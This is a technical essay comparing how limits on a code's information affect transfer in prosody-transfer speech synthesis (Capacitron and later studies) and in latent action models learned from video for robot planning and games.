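The single-speaker experiments used audiobook recordings by one narrator, with 50,086 utterances (36.5 hours) for training and 912 for testing. Battenberg and colleagues set limits of 10, 50, 100 and 300 nats per utterance. At each limit, they compared an encoder that received only the recording with one that also received a summary of the spoken text.

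Native speakers rated the naturalness of the output from 1 to 5. In a separate test, they heard the reference and two synthetic versions, one from Capacitron and one from a baseline model with no access to the reference. They judged which version was closer to the reference in intonation, stress, speaking rate and pauses. The similarity score runs from −3 to 3, and a negative score means the baseline sounded closer.

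| Encoder told the text? | Limit (nats) | Similarity, same text | Similarity, new text | Naturalness, new text | Naturalness, codes drawn from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 4.40 | 4.44 |
| No | 50 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 4.03 | 4.04 |
| No | 100 | 1.20 | −0.28 | 3.25 | 3.40 |
| No | 300 | 1.63 | −0.50 | 2.73 | 2.34 |
| Yes | 10 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Yes | 50 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 4.33 | 4.36 |
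| Yes | 100 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 4.27 | 4.31 |
| Yes | 300 | 1.51 | 1.17 | 4.16 | 3.81 |

For comparison, the baseline scored 4.49 for naturalness and the real recordings scored 4.58.

When the output repeated the reference's own sentence, similarity rose with the limit for both encoders, and naturalness stayed between 4.37 and 4.46. A test on the same text would therefore have shown little difference between the two encoders. On new text, the encoder that was not given the text did best at 50 nats. At 100 nats, its output was already less similar to the reference than the baseline's.

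A tighter limit made this encoder's codes more general. Lowering the limit from 300 nats to 10 raised naturalness on new text from 2.73 to 4.40, but left almost nothing of the reference in the output. Giving the encoder the text worked much better. At 100 nats, the text-aware encoder's similarity score was more than twice the other encoder's best, and its output also sounded more natural. Lowering its limit from 100 nats to 10 changed naturalness by only 0.04, within the margin of error, and removed nearly all the similarity.

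### How text gets into the code

The split of the rate into information and mismatch has a conditional form that helps to explain these results. Let T be the text, and let q(z|t) be the pooled distribution of codes for all the ways of speaking one text t. Multiplying and dividing by q(z|t) inside the logarithm gives

R = I(X;Z|T) + average KL(q(z|t) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how much the code reveals about the recording beyond its words, including its prosody. The second measures how far the distribution of each text's codes is from the prior. If the second term is zero, every text has the same distribution of codes, so a code from one sentence is just as typical of any other.

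The second term itself has two parts:

average KL(q(z|t) ‖ p(z)) = I(Z;T) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

I(Z;T) is the information the code carries about the text, and the last term is the aggregate KL. Both equations follow from a lemma in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, where Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018) try to keep sensitive attributes such as gender out of a code. The equations hold for both of Capacitron's encoders. Withholding the text from the encoder does not keep information about the text out of the code, because the recording contains the words. Song and colleagues make the same point about sensitive attributes.

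Training does discourage information about the text. The decoder already has the text, so a nat spent on it adds β to the objective and saves no distortion. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, build a method on this effect. With the rate standing in for the mutual information, their bound becomes

I(Z;T) ≤ R − (H(X|T) − D)

H(X|T) is the lowest distortion possible for a decoder that has only the text. The bracket is therefore the amount by which the code reduces distortion, and the code's information about the text cannot exceed the part of the rate that does not reduce distortion. A looser limit corresponds to a lower β, which weakens the pressure to remove information about the text from the code.

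A toy example shows why it helps to give the encoder the text. Suppose the code has to convey only how long an utterance lasts, with a squared error of 0.1. The length predicted from the text has a standard deviation of 2 seconds across sentences, and the speaker's departure from that prediction has a standard deviation of 1 second. An encoder that receives the text can send just the departure, which takes ½ ln(1/0.1) = 1.15 nats. An encoder that receives only the total length has to send that instead, which takes 1.91 nats. The extra 0.76 nats are information about the text.

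In both cases the best decoder starts from the length the text predicts and moves 90% of the way to the length the code indicates. Suppose a reference lasted 7.5 seconds when its text predicted 7, and we pair its code with a text that predicts 3 seconds. With the text-aware encoder, the new utterance lasts 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 3.45 seconds, slightly slow like the reference. With the other encoder, it lasts 3 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 7.05 seconds, far too long for such a short sentence. If we tighten the second encoder's limit to 0.41 nats, the decoder moves only 20% of the way, and the utterance lasts 3.9 seconds. The tighter limit prevents the worst mismatch by making the decoder rely more on the text, but it also discards most of the speaker's timing.

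Battenberg and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. They think an encoder without the text has to divide the code space into regions for different utterance lengths, so an arbitrary code is unlikely to suit a text of arbitrary length. They did not test this directly, but it fits the fall in naturalness both for new text and for codes drawn from the prior. A real encoder receives the whole recording, so it could in principle recognise the words and infer the departure. Supplying the text means it doesn't have to learn to do this.

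### A different voice

To study transfer between speakers, Battenberg and colleagues trained on 419,966 utterances (327 hours) from 58 voices of the kind used in voice assistants. They tested on nine of these speakers, with a limit of 150 nats. Both encoders received the text this time, and one also received the identity of the reference speaker. They used a classifier to check whether the output had the target speaker's voice.

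| Encoder told | Similarity to reference | Naturalness, transfer | Target voice recognised, transfer | Naturalness, prior | Target voice recognised, prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.36 | 3.99 | 80.1% | 3.67 | 78.0% |
| Text and speaker | 0.44 | 4.10 | 95.8% | 3.91 | 94.9% |

The classifier identified the speaker in 96.9% of real recordings, so the encoder given the speaker's identity came close to the highest score that could be expected. The conditional identity applies here too, with the speaker in place of the text. An encoder given the speaker's identity can describe pitch relative to that person's usual range, and the decoder can apply the description to another person's range. Speaker recognition improved with no detectable loss of prosody, since the similarity scores differed by less than their margins of error.

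An earlier prosody-transfer model by Skerry-Ryan and colleagues, which did not limit the rate, produced the wrong voice 79% of the time. Battenberg and colleagues credit their capacity limit with reducing this to about 20%, even when the encoder was not given the speaker's identity. However, their encoder was given the text, and they tested only one limit on multiple speakers, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the limit.

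### Good samples from a nearly empty space

These experiments also test the previous section's patch-counting argument. The training set has 50,086 utterances, and the logarithm of that number is 10.8 nats. At a rate of 100 nats, at least 89 nats must therefore be aggregate KL on the training set, and by the patch-counting argument the training codes cover less than 10⁻³⁸ of the prior. Yet with the text-aware encoder, codes drawn from the prior produced speech with a naturalness of 4.31, not far below the baseline's 4.49.

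With the other encoder, the count is the same but naturalness was only 3.40, so coverage by training codes can't explain the difference. More likely, the text-aware encoder gives each region of the code space much the same meaning for every sentence. The decoder can then learn from one sentence how to use a region that another sentence's codes never reached. This has limits, since naturalness for prior samples fell to 3.81 at 300 nats.

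The conditional identity, too, is informative about reuse only when we average over all the ways people might have spoken each sentence. If each sentence occurs only once in the training set, the text already identifies the recording, so I(X;Z|T) measured on that set is zero and the whole rate counts as mismatch, whichever encoder we use.

### A code with two limits

A detailed code leaves little room for variation, so the same code and text always give the same rendition. The two-level version of Capacitron described earlier lets a user keep the high-level code and draw a new low-level code for each rendition.

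Battenberg and colleagues measured the distance between two recordings by aligning them in time and averaging the difference between their spectra. Without any code, the distance to the reference was 6.05. The table gives the distances when only the high-level code came from the reference.

| High-level limit (nats) | Additional low-level limit (nats) | Distance to reference | Distance between renditions |
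|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 5.52 | 4.64 |
| 20 | 100 | 5.45 | 4.67 |
| 50 | 50 | 5.17 | 4.25 |
| 50 | 100 | 5.17 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.95 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.00 | 4.15 |

Raising the high-level limit brought the output closer to the reference and made the renditions more alike. Raising the low-level limit slightly increased the variation between renditions. When the low-level code also came from the reference, the output's distance from the reference was between 4.80 and 4.99, and the renditions differed from each other by less than 3.9.

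One model can thus produce both close copies and looser imitations. But these tests used a single speaker and repeated the reference's sentence, so they don't show whether the high-level code is better suited to new text.

### Is a narrow code enough by itself?

Later studies confirm that codes tend to stay tied to the sentence and speaker they came from. *Do Prosody Transfer Models Transfer Prosody?* (Sigurgeirsson and King, 2023) tested Daft-Exprt, a model whose encoder receives only the recording. The model doesn't limit the code's information in nats, but a penalty discourages the code from identifying the speaker. Listeners rated its prosody transfer at 61.5 out of 100 when the text was the same as in the recording and 49.3 when the text was new. Naturalness fell from 3.2 to 2.4. Asked whether the output sounded more like the target speaker or the reference speaker, listeners chose the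 target only 46.1% of the time.

Sigurgeirsson and King also trained versions that used either the same sentence read by someone else or an utterance with a similar pitch contour as the reference, rather than the target recording. On new text these versions scored 30.4 and 28.4, little better than the 25.5 of a version trained with random references. Sigurgeirsson and King conclude that such models do not learn a transferable representation of prosody.

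That conclusion seems too strong. Even a similar recording leaves many details of the target unpredictable, so this kind of training makes the reference less useful to the decoder. The original model's 49.3 also suggests that it carried some prosody over to new sentences. The study did not test Capacitron or any other model whose encoder takes the text as input.

Many recent systems limit the information in the code by quantisation, which replaces each part of the code with the nearest entry in a fixed list. However, *Voiced-Aware Style Extraction and Style Direction Adjustment for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025) warns that quantisation alone does not make a style code independent of the words. *GEPARD* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the code copies the reference clip and the decoder ignores the text. It adds a loss that pulls together the codes of different sentences by the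 same speaker. Such leakage can also inflate test scores, so *Emotional Text-To-Speech Based on Mutual-Information-Guided Emotion-Timbre Disentanglement* (2025) always tests with a reference whose text differs from the target's.

Researchers disagree about how much the width of the code matters. In the voice converter *AUTOVC* (2019), narrowing the code made the speaker harder to identify from it and raised the reconstruction error. The paper reports that tuning the width worked better than training against a speaker classifier. *Vevo* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the size of the quantiser's codebook in the same way. According to *Overview of the Amphion Toolkit (v0.2)* (2025), shrinking the codebook filters out first the sound of the voice and then much of the speaking style.

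Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis*, found that the training objective matters more. They trained a speech generator that received only the code, so any trace of the original speaker in its output had to come from the code. They then measured the error rate of a speaker-verification system, where 50% means the output reveals nothing about the original speaker.

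With a list of 256 entries, both of the quantised codes below can carry at most 400 bits per second.

| What the code was trained to do | Form of the code | Verification error |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild speech features | 256 entries | 15.7% |
| Transcribe the words | 256 entries | 46.6% |
| Transcribe the words | 256 continuous numbers | 8.6% |
| Transcribe the words | 8 continuous numbers | 39.7% |

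Shrinking the list from 1,024 entries to 64 raised the first code's error only from 12.8% to 20.3%. Removing information about the speaker thus required both a narrow code and an objective for which the voice was irrelevant. This agrees with Moyer and colleagues' argument. The first code was trained with a decoder that did not receive the speaker's identity, so information about the voice still lowered the loss.

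The older *Improving Zero-shot Voice Style Transfer via Disentangled Representation Learning* (2021) supports the same conclusion. Its method adds an explicit objective for separating the speaker from the words. On speaker verification, this method scored 80% and AUTOVC scored 41% when both used wider codes.

### Limits when the encoder knows the text and speaker

*ProsoCodec* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to think that the limit matters even when the encoder knows the context, though Capacitron's results might suggest it hardly does. The voice converter in the study supplies the text and a description of the speaker to both the encoder and the decoder. The encoder also passes a quantised code to the decoder, and the study varied the size of this code. The scores below are for converting one person's speech into another's voice.

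| Limit (bits per second) | Words wrong | Similarity to target voice | Similarity to original voice | Pitch error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.5% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 150 | 4.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 75 | 6.2% | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| No code | 6.0% | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

Each tighter limit made the output less like the original speaker and more like the target, but the pitch followed the original less closely. Choi and colleagues chose 150 bits per second as a compromise. That is at most 104 nats per second, or 208 to 832 nats for their 2- to 8-second test clips, compared with 150 nats for a whole utterance in Capacitron's speaker test.

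The trade-off probably remains because a short description of a speaker omits some details of the voice. Those details still help the decoder rebuild the original, so training rewards including them in the code. Removing the speaker description from both networks increased the similarity to the original voice from 0.166 to 0.186. Removing the text as well raised the share of wrong words from 6.8% to 86.6%, but this is weak evidence about the encoder because the decoder had lost the text too.

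### Codes predicted from the text

Often there is no reference recording, so a second network has to predict the code from the text. In *On granularity of prosodic representations in expressive text-to-speech*, Babianski, Pokora and colleagues (2023) compared variational codes for whole utterances, single words and single phonemes (the individual sounds of speech). They trained their models on about 250 hours of audiobooks and used speech recognition to count the wrong words in the output.

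With a KL weight of 10⁻⁵, phoneme codes taken from the real recording allowed almost perfect reconstruction. When the second network predicted the codes instead, 3.59% of words were wrong, compared with 2.29% for real recordings. Raising the weight to 10⁻³ lowered the error rate for predicted codes to 2.17%. The tighter limit may have made the codes easier to predict or the decoder more tolerant of errors, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

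The word codes needed no such increase, since only 2.13% of words were wrong at the original weight of 10⁻⁵. Listeners found speech from word codes more natural than speech from phoneme codes when the codes were predicted, and equally natural when they came from real recordings. Speech from utterance codes sounded less natural in both tests. Describing prosody at a suitable level of detail thus improved naturalness more than a heavier penalty on the phoneme codes did. Raising that penalty further, to 10⁻², still left 2.17% of words wrong, and Babianski and colleagues warn that such increases can degrade the sound.

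## How much information should a code for an action carry if it is to transfer?

Just as a code for intonation has to work with a new sentence, a code for an action has to work in a new scene. Most videos come with no record of the actions in them, such as the commands that moved a robot's arm. A *latent action model* is meant to infer the actions from the frames alone. An encoder receives the past frames and the next frame, and outputs a code for what changed. A second network, the predictor, has to produce the next frame from the past frames and the code. After training, a user can give the predictor a code from one video and a frame from another. If the code stands for "move left", something in the second video should move left.

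The encoder receives the frame that the predictor must produce, so without a limit it could copy that frame into the code. Predictions would then be perfect, but transferring the code to a new scene would replace that scene with the old one. If the limit is too tight, the code carries no information and the predictor must predict from past frames alone.

The conditional identity for speech applies here too, with the past frames in place of the text:

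R = I(next frame; Z | past) + average KL(q(z|past) ‖ p(z))

As with the text in speech, training discourages the code from repeating what the past frames already show, because repetition would raise the second term. The first term is the information the code adds to the past frames. It includes the action, but also any other unpredictable change, such as leaves moving in the wind. A limit on the rate doesn't distinguish between the two, so the code keeps whatever reduces the prediction error most.

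### Three limits on codes from web video

Most earlier studies used video games or robots on tabletops, where little moves except the agent. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, instead trained models on YouTube videos, in which people dance, cars drive into view and the camera moves. The models predict the output of V-JEPA 2, a frozen, pretrained video network, rather than pixels. A separate decoder turns the predictions into images for viewing and scoring. Each action code has 128 numbers.

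They compared three ways to limit the code:

- a KL penalty, as in a VAE, with eight values of β from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻³
- a sparsity penalty that pushes most of the 128 numbers towards zero, with extra terms that stop the encoder from simply shrinking the whole code
- quantisation, with lists of 16 to 32,768 entries

Varying the KL or sparsity penalty could move the prediction error almost anywhere between that of an unlimited code and that of no code. Quantised codes gave errors close to those with no code. When a man walked into a room, models with loose KL or sparsity limits rendered him clearly, while the best quantised model produced a blob. One entry from a list of 32,768 carries at most 10.4 nats, which may be too little for such an event.

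Garrido and colleagues use "capacity" to mean how much a code lowers prediction error on web videos, and do not report rates in nats. Their results therefore show which settings are tighter than others, but can't be compared with limits given in nats, such as the 150-nat limit in Capacitron's speaker test.

To check for copying, they spliced unrelated videos together. Earlier frames don't help predict the first frame after a splice, so a model can predict it well only if the code contains it. They measured error with LPIPS, which scores how different two images look (lower is better). The error at least doubled at the splice for every model, so none of them was copying whole frames. With the KL limit, it rose from 0.33 to 0.69 at the tight setting and from 0.21 to 0.54 at the loose one. The loose code's lower error at the splice suggests that it did carry more of the new scene. More of the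 scene also appeared in the reconstructions as the limit loosened, though in very poor quality.

### What survives a move to another video

When codes from one randomly chosen video are applied to another, there is no correct output to compare the prediction with, so Garrido and colleagues used a round trip. They inferred codes from video A, applied them to video B, inferred codes again from the predicted version of B, and applied those to A. If the action is preserved in both transfers, the prediction of A should be nearly as good as with the original codes. They ran this test on Kinetics, a collection of videos of human activities, and RECON, a set of recordings from a robot driving outdoors.

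| Limit | Setting | Kinetics, original codes | Kinetics, after round trip | RECON, original codes | RECON, after round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Tight | 0.30 | 0.34 (×1.13) | 0.29 | 0.33 (×1.15) |
| KL | Loose | 0.20 | 0.26 (×1.34) | 0.20 | 0.24 (×1.22) |
| Sparsity | Tight | 0.26 | 0.31 (×1.20) | 0.24 | 0.29 (×1.21) |
| Sparsity | Loose | 0.19 | 0.24 (×1.30) | 0.20 | 0.23 (×1.14) |
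| Quantised | Tight | 0.32 | 0.33 (×1.03) | 0.32 | 0.33 (×1.03) |
| Quantised | Loose | 0.27 | 0.29 (×1.07) | 0.26 | 0.27 (×1.05) |

The looser code usually lost more in the round trip, except among the sparse codes on RECON. This is in line with the trade-off between precision and generality in speech. But even after the trip, every loose code predicted better than the tight code of the same kind did before it. On Kinetics, for example, the loose KL code ended at 0.26 and the tight one started at 0.30.

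The multipliers can mislead, because a predictor that ignored its code would make the same prediction before and after the trip and score a perfect ×1.00. The quantised codes have the smallest losses in the table, but they also improved the predictions least. A code that copied the next frame would pass as well, so the splicing test is needed alongside this one. The round trip also tests only whether the encoder could recover the motion in video B, not whether that motion was the right one.

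In one example, codes from a video of a man walking left were applied to a ball in flight. With a very tight limit on the information in the codes, the ball continued on its path. As the limit loosened, the ball slowed down and eventually moved left in a straight line. The codes describe motion at a place in the image, because YouTube videos share no body or set of controls. When codes from a walking man were applied to a scene with two people, only the person nearest to his position in the original frame started to walk.

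The code seems to become more tied to a particular place as the limit on its information loosens. At some of the loosest settings, the round trip recovered the movement of a person's upper body but not of the legs. A looser code therefore described the motion more exactly, but in a way that fitted the other video less well.

### From robot commands to codes

The codes are useful for a robot only if known commands can be converted into them. Garrido and colleagues trained a small controller network to do this conversion, without changing the predictor. The controller also needed the current frame. Without it, the predicted robot arm stayed still, because the same command moves the arm in different directions across the image depending on the camera's position.

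They then used the predictor to plan. In the robot-arm test, a search procedure proposed 300 sequences of three commands, predicted the result of each, kept the ten whose predicted results were closest to an image of the goal, and refined them over 15 rounds. The planning error is the distance between the chosen plan's total movement and the movement in the real recording, averaged over 64 trials. The navigation test on RECON used a standard measure of error in the planned path.

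| Limit | Setting | Arm: prediction error, inferred codes | Arm: prediction error, controller | Arm: planning error (metres) | Navigation: path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Tight | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| KL | Middle | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| KL | Loose | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Sparsity | Tight | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Sparsity | Middle | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
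| Sparsity | Loose | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.42 |

Garrido and colleagues draw slightly different conclusions in their text and in the caption to their chart of these results. In the text, they write that looser codes can give the best planning even when their predictions are worse, and in the caption, that a middle setting performs best overall. Each conclusion fits part of the evidence. Predictions from the controller were best at the middle setting for both kinds of limit. Planning for the arm was best at the loosest setting for both, but with the KL limit the advantage over the middle setting was only a centimetre, too little to count over 64 trials. In navigation, the two settings were practically equal. The clearest result is that the tightest limit harmed planning for the arm. Compared with the middle setting, it more than quadrupled the error with the KL penalty and nearly doubled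 it with the sparsity penalty.

Prediction quality drops with the loosest codes, probably because they contain details of the next frame that no command determines, so the controller can't supply them. Planning may suffer less because it only has to rank the candidate plans correctly.

For comparison, a model trained on real robot commands had a planning error of 0.15 metres, and the best such model reached 0.05. The choice of training videos mattered about as much as the limit on information. A sparse model had a planning error of 0.14 metres when trained on web video alone and 0.08 when trained on robot video alone.

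### Counting tokens instead of nats

When all videos share one penalty, each nat is penalised equally whether the scene is nearly still or a crowded street. Yoshimoto, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FlexLAM*, study a stricter limit, where every transition gets the same number of tokens. Each token is one of 1,000 symbols and can carry at most ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats, so the limits for codes of 4, 16 and 64 tokens are about 28, 111 and 442 nats.

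A token count caps the information each code can carry, much like the "structural capacity" of a speech encoder, whereas a KL limit constrains an average, which some inputs may exceed. A token count also doesn't penalise information below the cap or pull the codes towards a prior.

The experiments used DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person, three-dimensional game tasks. The models learned codes from videos of an expert agent that did not include its commands. A small translator network then learned to turn codes into commands using labels for 0.025% of the data. During play, a third network predicted the next code and the translator converted it into a command.

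Yoshimoto and colleagues expected problems with codes that were too short or too long. A short code may lack the detail needed to distinguish two commands, while a long one contains many details unrelated to commands, and a translator trained on few labels may rely on the wrong ones. This risk is greatest when all the labels come from one task, because an irrelevant detail may predict the command there, as the room predicted the reward in the DARLA example.

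Their remedy keeps the 64 tokens but changes the training. For each example, they draw a length between 0 and 64, keep that many tokens from the start of the code, and replace the rest with a placeholder. The predictor and the translator can both use only the tokens that were kept. The first token is kept for 64 of the 65 possible lengths and the last for only one, so training puts the most useful information at the front. This lets a user choose the length after training.

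The averages below cover 11 tasks, as percentages of the expert's score.

| Model | Most it can carry (nats) | Labels from all tasks | Labels from one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | – | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Fixed length, 2 small tokens | 3.2 | 11.9 | – |
| Fixed length, 64 tokens | 442 | 17.5 | 11.6 |
| Variable length, first token only | 6.9 | 17.2 | – |
| Variable length, all 64 tokens | 442 | 28.8 | 16.0 |

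(The paper's per-task results give random play as a percentage of the expert's score but the trained models as raw scores. Dividing the raw scores by the expert's puts them on one scale, and reproduces the 28.8% that the paper reports elsewhere.)

The variable-length model scored 20.8% with 4 tokens, 27.3% with 16 and 28.8% with 64, and beat separately trained fixed-length models at all three lengths. The two 64-token models have the same cap, so the 11-point difference between them comes from how training arranged the information. However, a single visual-search task accounts for 5 of those points.

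With labels from one laser-tag task, the fixed 64-token model scored 6% of the expert's score on a water-maze task, below the 14% from random play and the 27% from the variable-length model. Yoshimoto and colleagues call the variable-length model more stable under narrow labels. It stayed ahead on average, but it lost 45% of its average score when the labels narrowed, compared with 34% for the fixed model. The per-task results include no short fixed code under narrow labels, so they don't show that a tighter cap would have prevented the failure.

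More labels reduce the need for a bottleneck. With 0.5% of the data labelled, a network that predicted commands directly from the frames could beat networks that translated codes from a frozen encoder into commands. The codes again gave better results when the labels were also used to adjust the encoder.

### The same rate, different meanings

A KL limit can be too tight even at the usual β = 1. In *AdaWorld*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a standard VAE could not express the variety of changes between frames, and lowered β to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Lowering β further made different actions easier to tell apart, but reduced the overlap between codes for the same action in different environments. They show this trade-off only in a two-dimensional map of the codes from three environments, and do not report transfer scores for each β.

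AdaWorld measured transfer against a quantised code with eight entries, which can carry at most 2.1 nats. Each model had to apply the action from one video to the first frame of another. Human judges accepted 70.5% of AdaWorld's attempts on simulated robot tasks and 61.5% on videos of everyday actions, compared with 3.5% and 21.5% for the quantised code. The two codes differ in form as well as in the amount of information they carry, so the comparison cannot show how many nats the task needs.

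Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Olaf-World*, argue that no choice of β solves a more basic problem. Training compares each prediction only with the next frame of the same video, so nothing requires a code to mean the same thing in two scenes. Take any trained model. In each scene c, pass the encoder's output through a reversible function G_c, and let the predictor undo it before use:

new code = G_c(old code), new prediction = old predictor(past, G_c⁻¹(new code))

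The two changes cancel, so every prediction stays the same. But a code from scene A now goes through the wrong inverse in scene B.

A KL penalty rules out most such functions, because they would change the rate or require noise that a standard encoder can't produce. It still permits swapping coordinates and reversing their signs. Suppose "forward" has μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 in a street and μ = −1 and σ = 0.5 in a forest, and "backward" has the opposite means. Each code has a KL of 0.82 nats, because μ appears in the formula only as μ². The predictor can infer the scene from the past frames and decode the sign accordingly. A code for "forward" from the street will then move the camera backward in the forest.

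If both actions are equally common in both scenes, the codes have the same distribution in each scene. The code then carries no information about the scene, and both terms of the identity at the start of this section are the same as in a model with consistent signs. Tightening the limit would therefore not favour the consistent model.

By this argument, the training loss permits such reversals, but they may not happen. Networks share their weights across scenes, and one rule for all scenes is usually easier to learn than a separate one for each. To encourage a shared meaning, Jiang and colleagues add a loss that compares the average code over a short clip with the average change in the features of a frozen video network. They compared this method with AdaWorld's, using the same β of 2 × 10⁻⁴, by training a linear classifier to recognise eight actions from the codes. The scores are macro-F1,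 which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Classifier trained on → tested on | AdaWorld's method | With the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| First person → first person | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| First person → third person | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Third person → third person | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Third person → first person | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The added loss improved recognition across viewpoints, but it improved recognition within a viewpoint more. Much of the gain must therefore come from codes that describe actions better in general. Recognition is still worse across viewpoints than within one, which suggests that the codes' meanings still differ somewhat between viewpoints.

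### Taking appearance out of the code

In speech, an encoder that was given the text could leave it out of its code. *DiLA* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to video by giving appearance its own route to the decoder. One pathway keeps colours, textures and other lasting details, while the other handles the scene's layout. The action code has to predict only how that layout changes.

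Zhang and colleagues compared their model, DiLA, with versions that limited the action code by quantisation or by a KL penalty with β = 10⁻⁴. Over 16 predicted frames, the LPIPS error was 0.263 for DiLA, 0.334 for the quantised version and 0.346 for the KL version. After transfer from one video to another and back, the errors were 0.343, 0.442 and 0.434 respectively. DiLA's codes also gave the most accurate linear estimates of robot commands on four datasets not used in its training. They conclude that the common bottlenecks are often too restrictive.

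However, they tried only one setting of each, so a looser KL limit might have done as well. The KL version lost proportionally slightly less in the round trip than DiLA (25% against 30%). DiLA also limits its codes, by penalising their size and computing them only from changes in layout. The separate pathway for appearance clearly mattered, because without it the error rose to 0.344 before the round trip and 0.451 after, even with five times as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues still prefer a smaller bottleneck when the aim is a more abstract action.

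### Low leakage from an unused code

In *CLAW*, Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) try to prevent copying without limiting how much information the code carries. During training, their predictor also has to produce the next frame from the code alone, without the past. Any success means the code contains part of the frame, so the encoder is trained to make this prediction fail. The pressure starts near zero and grows, which gives the predictor time to learn to use the code.

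Codes are evaluated on *controllability* and *leakage*. Controllability is how many decibels of accuracy a prediction loses when a random code replaces the right one. Leakage compares how well a code works in the scene it came from and in other scenes where the same action took place. It is zero if the code works equally well in all of these scenes and one if the code is a copy of the next frame.

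On Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the results were:

| Model | Controllability (decibels) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| AdaWorld (KL penalty) | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| CLAW without the adversarial pressure | 2.47 | 0.05 |
| CLAW | 8.31 | 0.28 |
| CoMo (contrastive training) | 7.43 | 0.44 |
| LAPO (quantised) | 9.14 | 0.42 |

AdaWorld has almost no leakage, but its predictor hardly uses the code. A code that has no effect performs equally badly in every scene, so it appears to transfer perfectly. Ayalew and colleagues therefore interpret leakage only together with controllability. Their own model had less leakage without the adversarial pressure, but it reached its goal in 27% of planning trials on Crafter, compared with 68% for the full version.

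A code can contain information that the predictor doesn't use. Ayalew and colleagues trained agents to imitate the codes from expert videos. With AdaWorld's codes, the agents harvested wood in 43.5% of Crafter games, compared with 25% for random play and 86% with CLAW's codes. AdaWorld's encoder must have captured something about the actions, even though its predictor had learned to make almost no use of the code.
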